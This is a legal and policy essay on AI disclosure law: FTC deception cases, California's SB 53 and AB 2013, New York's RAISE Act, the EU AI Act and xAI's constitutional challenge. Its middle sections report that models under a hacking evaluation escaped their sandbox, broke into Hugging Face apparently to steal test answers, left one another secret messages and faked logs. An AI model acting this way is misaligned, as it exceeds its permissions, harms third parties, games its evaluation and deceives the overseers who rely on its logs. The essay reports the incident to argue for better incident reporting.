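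In that class action, *Landsheft v. Apple*, iPhone buyers alleged that Apple had advertised AI features before they were available. In May 2026, Apple agreed to a proposed settlement of $250 million, covering roughly 37 million phones. The settlement, which private lawyers obtained, is about five times what Growth Cave's customers lost. A large company has more reason to fear a suit like this than an FTC order.

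A gentler route is the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that reviews national advertising. Its decisions have no legal force, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers read them. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop an "Available Now" claim for AI features it had not fully released. That June it examined Microsoft's claim that 67 to 75 percent of users said its Copilot assistant made them more productive. The division found that the underlying study measured how productive people felt, not how much they got done. Both companies disagreed with parts of the findings but said they would follow the recommendations. Fleischaker notes that premature availability claims and productivity claims based on users' perceptions both recur in AI advertising.

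Securities law also protects investors from deceptive claims about AI. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. In January 2025 it took its first AI-washing action against a publicly traded company, Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for restaurant orders. According to the website State of AI, the SEC found that Presto had not disclosed that another company developed and owned the AI, or that people had to step in far more often than investors would have thought. Presto paid no fine. Shareholders have also filed several class actions over AI claims in 2026. Securities law will matter more to frontier developers as they go public, because public companies must tell investors about material risks. But they only have to report what matters to investors, and a danger to the public may have little effect on the share price.

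### Frontier developers and silence

None of the FTC's thirteen AI-washing cases was against a frontier developer. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and state suits against frontier developers, may change this, but so far the agency has mostly pursued get-rich schemes and small software companies.

Supporters of existing law can argue that it is working, because frontier developers employ good lawyers, know the rules and mostly avoid flatly false claims. Developers also sell subscriptions, and a customer who finds that a chatbot can't write code will cancel. The FTC's deception statement says that sellers have little reason to lie about cheap, frequently purchased products that buyers can easily evaluate.

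A less flattering explanation is that the FTC has brought the cases it could prove. It is easy to show that a product advertised as 98 percent accurate was right only 53 percent of the time, or that a service didn't listen to conversations as advertised. It is much harder to show that a developer misdescribed its training data or understated how often a model misbehaves in internal use, since customers can't observe either. We can't tell from the enforcement record which explanation is right, because both would produce a similar list of cases.

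Companies that say nothing pose the more serious problem. Under the FTC's test, an omission is deceptive if the missing information was needed to prevent a claim or a reasonable expectation from misleading people. Selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a developer who knew that its coding assistant regularly deleted customers' files could be liable even if it never advertised the assistant as reliable. But the FTC also says that not every omission is deceptive, "even if providing the information would benefit consumers".

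Suppose a developer discovers that its model can help someone make a biological weapon and doesn't disclose it. A customer who bought the model to write emails still gets the product they expected. The people in danger may never have bought anything from the company, and deception law does little for them because it protects people's choices as buyers.

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, which need not involve a false statement. The commission must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. In principle this could cover a dangerous model. But in the Rytr decision, the commission faulted the original complaint for not showing a likely injury, and stressed that people benefit from new tools even though almost all tools have illegal uses. A commission that reads the law this way will probably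 not use it against a developer before harm occurs.

Enforcement also takes time. Workado's claims about how it trained its detector were online in October 2023, and the final order came in August 2025. A delay of nearly two years is tolerable for a bad text detector, since customers can get an emailed apology or even a refund, but it is too long for a model that could cause a disaster in its first month.

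Italy has gone further than the US in acting against companies that fail to disclose their products' limitations. In June 2025 its competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly about hallucinations. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the authority treated this failure as a possible unfair commercial practice. DeepSeek had shown only a generic notice that its answers were "for reference only", according to Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*.

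The authority closed the case in December 2025 after DeepSeek made binding commitments, including a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type, telling them to verify the answers. The AGCM reported that by the end of April 2026 it had closed similar cases against France's Mistral and the Turkish company behind the chatbot NOVA AI, again without finding that anyone had broken the law. DeepSeek and Mistral both train their own large models, so Italy has used ordinary consumer law to change what serious AI developers tell the public.

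Still, the Italian authority could ask for a warning that chatbots make things up because the problem was already well known in the field. If a developer finds a new danger in its own tests and tells nobody, a consumer agency won't know to ask for a warning about it.

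## The case for compulsory disclosure of risks

Supporters of compulsory disclosure want the law to require frontier developers to report which severe risks they look for, what their tests found and what has gone wrong.

An incident in July 2026 supports the case for compulsory disclosure. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with its usual filters against cyberattacks switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got online by exploiting an unknown flaw in the one service that fetched outside software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The public found out largely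 because the models happened to attack a company that noticed and spoke up.

Law enforcement knew little more than newspaper readers did. In early August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote to OpenAI, threatening "decisive action". Their letter relies on news stories and the two companies' own blog posts for its facts.

Disclosure also helps legislators who don't yet know what else to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave society exposed. A disclosure law is a sensible response because it produces some of the missing evidence and would do fairly little harm if it proved to be a mistake. If the risks turn out to be small, the reports should show that too, and the main loss will be the time lawyers spent on them.

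Compulsory disclosure would add little cost because the largest developers already write most of the documents. SB 53's findings describe published safety frameworks as an industry practice, but add that not every developer's reporting is consistent or sufficient. Anthropic, whose system cards already run to hundreds of pages, supported the bill. People wary of regulation can also accept mandatory disclosure. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the free-market think tank AEI, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

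### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers only "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law would not cover a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

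"Large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, have several extra duties. The most important is to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The duty to comply turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. But the law doesn't decide what the company promises, and a company could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessment by explaining that it doesn't use any.

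A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This seems to allow the company to release a model under a new rule a few weeks before publishing it.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the time they release it. Smaller developers need only give their web address, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, lets a system card count as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep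 the full text for five years.

The public sees these documents, but other reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. Internal use matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before customers can buy it.

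Journalists can't obtain these reports through public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that the state can share incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the office will also produce an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so a summary that conceals which company did what may contain little useful information.

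SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

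These strong protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. An engineer on the advertising team who discovers a serious danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that never published a transparency report would be breaking the law but doesn't appear to face a fine under it.

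### What the legislature gave up

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. The first, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

Wiener's new bill lost a good deal on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists what the drafters changed to satisfy opponents:

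- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, and told the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations instead.
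- They narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

The penalty is now at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for even the smallest company that could owe it, so a developer might reasonably worry more about the embarrassment. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late changes to who qualifies as a whistleblower. Leaving out contractors is a strange choice because developers hire outside workers to provoke bad behavior from their models, and those workers may be the first to see it.

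Some trade groups still opposed the result. Newsom was not especially proud of it either, saying it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

### The hack that nobody had to report

The narrower definition of an incident turned out to matter within a year. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

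1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit that behavior.

The Hugging Face hack didn't injure anyone or cause close to $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. According to KQED, this is because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

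This reading may be too generous to OpenAI. The exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI's test was supposed to measure hacking. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. OpenAI could still argue that none of this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

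The office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, because an agency that receives a report about every stolen password will miss the important incidents. But a model that escapes from a sealed environment and attacks another company is close to what the legislature said it feared. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either, and it became public only when Reuters reported it months later.

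A better definition would depend on what the model did, even if nobody was hurt. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses to fix faults before they kill someone, and the same reasoning applies here. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now agrees with part of this. In August, it asked that the law require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also wants stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

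### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

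New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may matter more than the deadline, because a short deadline achieves nothing if an incident doesn't qualify for reporting, and an office that can write rules might adapt to new kinds of incident without waiting for the legislature. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

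The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then assess and reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

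Under the code, a developer gives the EU AI Office its full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. It is required to publish only summaries of these, and only if they would help to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European regulator should therefore see considerably more than California's does, though the European public may see less than the public in California.

Under the code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face hack fits the five-day category better than it fits anything in SB 53, although OpenAI might dispute whether the code covers a test involving an unreleased model.

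The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
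|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Public | Changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| California: transparency report | Public | By the model's release | $1 million per violation |
| California: incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| California: report of imminent danger to life | Appropriate authority | 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
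| California: summary of internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | $1 million per violation |
| New York: incident report | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU: incident report | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of revenue or €15 million |

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that rating, such as protections against a model that sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

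*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

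The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The dispute still supports disclosure, since the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report. But if a company writes an unclear rule and then says, on the day it releases a model, that the rule doesn't apply, a prosecutor has to persuade a court that the company misread its own document. SB 53 would work better if developers had to settle such questions before a release.

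California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more visibly active on the Hugging Face hack. He opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, it had to follow its framework. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) in July that the models involved seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards before development continues. If Bonta agrees and can show that those safeguards were missing, he could have a case under the framework clause even if he has none under the incident clause.

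### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about SB 53 is that developers write their own standard. Johnston himself made it, summarizing the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law also lets a company weaken or abandon its commitments, as long as it publishes the new text and a reason. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

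Supporters can reply that nobody yet knows the right standard, and that a legislature guessing in 2025 would probably have chosen a bad one. Published frameworks at least let outsiders compare companies' promises. I think this is a good defense of SB 53 as a way to gather information, but a rather poor defense of it as a safety standard.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, admitted at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". This objection is hard to answer except by adding verification, as Illinois has done by requiring audits.

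Others worry about cost. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules OpenAI wants could become a "moat" protecting established developers from newer ones. This is a fair objection to compulsory monitoring and security, which OpenAI says have caused it "great cost and delays". It is a much weaker objection to a duty to publish documents, especially when the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

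Another objection is that companies could face fifty different state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. So far, the laws are similar enough that a developer can write one framework for both California and New York and satisfy both incident deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Both states can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own. However, New York has the power to write rules that could later make its requirements differ from California's, and a company that must decide within 72 hours whether an event counts as an incident would prefer a single definition.

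The Trump administration is trying to stop state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that put states at risk of losing federal broadband money over such laws, Government Technology reported. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes Congress, or an agency acting under powers Congress gave it, and SB 53 by its own terms doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. When Congress considered a preemption clause for a defense bill, 36 attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

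The case for a national rule is reasonable, since developers sell the same model in every state and a catastrophe would not stop at California's border. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, still thinks the federal government is the better regulator. But if Congress preempted state laws without passing a federal disclosure law, developers would have no legal duty in the United States to report these risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries about a subtler outcome, in which Congress copies SB 53 nationwide. If the federal law also barred states from going further, California could not fix the definition that let the Hugging Face hack go unreported.

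## The case for compulsory disclosure of training

Under SB 53, a developer can describe the dangers of a finished model at length without revealing how it made the model. Supporters of compulsory disclosure want that information too, because training affects people in ways they can't detect from the product.

Unless developers disclose their training data, an illustrator who sees Grok, xAI's chatbot, imitate a particular style can't tell whether xAI trained it on the original drawings or on someone else's copies. Patients can't find out whether a developer collected their posts from a support forum, and an employer can't see whether a hiring tool was trained mostly on men's résumés. Test scores are also hard to interpret, because a model trained on the questions may have memorized the answers. AI researchers told a federal appeals court in July 2026 that undisclosed data can hide this problem,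 personal information and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

Open datasets have let outsiders find serious faults. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of online images, and confirmed that it included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used part of the collection to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, took it down and later released a cleaned version. Thiel could search the collection because LAION had published it, but nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run the same search on their training data.

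### Data, methods and intended behavior

A disclosure rule could require developers to disclose their training data, their training methods, or how they wanted the model to behave. Most of the debate is about data, though inspecting the data doesn't necessarily reveal what a model learned from it.

Training methods include which behavior the developer rewarded and who judged it. Two companies could start with identical data and produce very different assistants if one rewarded caution and the other rewarded agreement. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 flattered users partly because OpenAI had trained it on their approval, and a list of datasets would not have revealed that risk.

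Some developers publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec explains, for example, whose instructions a model should follow when OpenAI, a business using the model and that business's customer disagree. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, even if Claude's own ethical judgment favors doing so. These documents help users distinguish faults from deliberate choices. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a politician, users can check whether the developer intended that. But the documents describe only the intended behavior, and a model may fall short of it.

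SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require developers to publish any of this. Other rules cover parts of it:

| Rule | Data | Methods | Intended behavior | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Summary | Data cleaning only | No | The public |
| EU public summary | Summary | Data processing only | No | The public |
| EU technical documentation | Yes | Yes | In part | The AI Office, on request |
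| Model report under the EU code | Outline | Outline | Yes | The AI Office |
| US order on federal AI purchases | No | No | Yes | The agency buying the model |

The EU's AI Office can learn much more about training than the public can. A provider must explain in its technical documentation how it trained the model, what main design choices it made and what it designed the model to optimize for. A provider that follows the EU's code of practice also tells the AI Office which principles the model should follow, how it should rank competing instructions and which topics it should refuse.

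Trump signed the purchasing order in July 2025 to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government. It lets companies show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing specifications, test results or the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The administration opposes most state AI rules, but it evidently sees some value in knowing how developers steer the models it buys.

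The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would extend public disclosure to training methods. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the bill would have the FTC set rules for disclosing where training data comes from, how developers train their models and whether they collect user data.

### California's AB 2013

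California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It applies to any system, free or paid, that was released since the start of 2022 and is available to the public in California. Developers must also post documentation before they release a substantial modification to a system.

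The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes from a court order:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are acceptable
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
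6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data

A developer can answer several of these questions with one word. Asked whether the training data includes copyrighted work, the developer of almost any model trained on the web can correctly say "yes", but a novelist can't learn from that answer whether a particular novel was used.

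The law is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may cover companies that materially modify somebody else's model. It also defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. The summary should therefore cover the example answers that workers write in post-training, but not the instructions those workers received. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, for operating aircraft, or for national defense.

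AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the likely route for enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's justice department has asked for money from that law's fund to enforce the disclosure duty. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer unless a court counts many separate violations.

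### Two developers' notices

OpenAI and the smaller developer Inflection AI have posted notices under the law. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems together. It lists the same broad sources that OpenAI describes elsewhere, such as public data, partners and users, and gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words). Popular AI notes that the summary dates the start of collection to around 2018. OpenAI describes the purpose of the data as helping its systems understand language and the world.

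Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's numbered topics more closely. It divides the sources into public, licensed and proprietary datasets. The proprietary ones include data that Inflection commissioned and "synthetic distilled data". On the topic of purpose, it refers to the company's mission to combine emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence".

A reader learns little from either notice. Inflection mentions distillation, which means it trained its model partly on another model's output and may have passed on that model's mistakes. But Inflection doesn't identify the other model in its entry on sources, or name any dataset owner except itself. OpenAI's "trillions of tokens" could mean three trillion or ninety. The descriptions of purpose are close to advertising, and few readers could tell which company wrote which list of sources.

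Anthropic's first notice was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Goodwin expects other companies to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's approach because many had been waiting to see what the largest developers would do.

The law's wording is part of the problem. An early version required "a description of each dataset", but the legislature changed this to a "high-level summary". The law firm ECJ explains that the change acknowledged that a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. ECJ still doubts that one summary covering all the datasets is enough. A list of sources isn't much use if the developer doesn't have to show which source supplied which dataset.

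A stricter California bill, AB 412, would let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had used their work and would require an answer within 30 days. AGORA's *California AB 412 (Use of copyrighted material in Generative AI)* (2025) describes exemptions for noncommercial research and for models that use public data. The bill would get the novelist an answer, but it would require more work from developers, who would have to identify the owners of a vast number of works. It stalled in July 2025. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2025) welcomed the delay and argued that the bill threatened small developers. OpenAI, a large developer, also opposes such a duty. Its copyright counsel told lawmakers in December 2025 that companies were already working with copyright holders, Wu (2025) reported in *OpenAI Urges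 Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, with sections on general information, data sources and data processing.

The template is more specific than AB 2013. Providers have to name the large public datasets they used. For scraped web data, they must identify their crawlers, give the collection dates and list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. If a provider used synthetic data from a model on the market, it should name that model, a detail Inflection's Californian notice left out. The section on processing covers how the provider respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

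A newspaper could use the list of domains to find out that a developer had scraped its website, though not which articles remained after filtering. The owner of a small site might not find it listed, because it fell outside the top 10 percent. The template also requires much less detail about private data. A provider that licensed material from copyright owners need only disclose that it did so and what kinds of content it obtained, which keeps the terms of its deals private.

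The EU's duty applies to each model separately. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Astra and its later releases, and states that the model is not a modified version of an earlier one. OpenAI dated it September 2, a day before it published Astra's system card. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, about three months after that model's system card and four days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. That timing looks like a response to the deadline, though it might be a coincidence.

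### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It posted a brief notice the next day, which it described as revealing no trade secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional claims.

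xAI argues first that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says that developers spend heavily to find data their rivals lack, and that a public description of the data would give those rivals "a roadmap". It also says that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about its training data.

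xAI has a useful precedent in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which its motion cites. In that 2002 case, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of each brand. This is awkward for California's supporters, since Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". But Massachusetts wanted the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, which is closer to a recipe than a high-level summary is.

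Judge Jesus Bernal rejected the property claim on March 4, 2026, because xAI had been too vague about its secrets. xAI had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way (PPC Land, 2026). Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, and xAI could return with specifics, since courts let companies describe secrets under seal. California's position also has a weakness, because accepting a more general summary takes less property but makes the summary less useful to consumers.

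xAI's second claim is that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech, because it helps people choose between models on the market. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data. xAI replied that the law's real purpose was to root out bias and so to influence what models say. But that language came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the law regulates a model's output.

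xAI's third claim is that the law is vague. It argued that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is open-ended, so developers can't know how much detail is enough. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint with no apparent difficulty. He reasoned that an open-ended list still gives companies more guidance than no list. This answers the complaint about definitions better than the one about detail. OpenAI and Inflection produced notices with little detail partly because nobody has told them what a more detailed one would look like.

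Bernal refused the injunction but did not dismiss the case. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its free speech claim if the evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to consumers, or that California required more than it needed to.

### What California has to prove

The state's burden depends on which constitutional test a court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when a law tells someone what to say. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. For AB 2013, it might have to show why voluntary summaries or government research would fail. Laws rarely survive this test.
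- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the *Central Hudson* case of 1980, applies to commercial speech. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. A survey or an experiment showing that buyers chose differently after reading a summary would be good evidence.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is the most lenient. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The state needs a sensible account of how the information helps people, but it usually doesn't need a study.

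Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses, but later decisions have made that less certain. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that required pregnancy centers opposed to abortion to post notices. It refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice about state-funded services including abortion, which it considered controversial. It also said California had not shown that a second notice, about centers' lack of a medical license, addressed more than a hypothetical harm. Companies have since used the case to challenge health warnings. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

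*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked it. The court suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but California had made them take positions on the state's own list of contested subjects. To distinguish AB 2013 from that law, California has to show that it requires facts about data, not opinions about bias. Most of AB 2013's twelve topics are clearly factual. The requirement to explain how datasets "further the intended purpose" of a system comes closest to compelling an opinion, but that opinion would hardly be political.

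Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial. He still applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertising. The choice matters because California would win fairly easily under *Zauderer* but may need real evidence about consumers under *Central Hudson*.

### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief argued that California had offered only "consumer curiosity" as a reason for the law, which is not a sufficient interest, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (the phrase is from the state's brief, as reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

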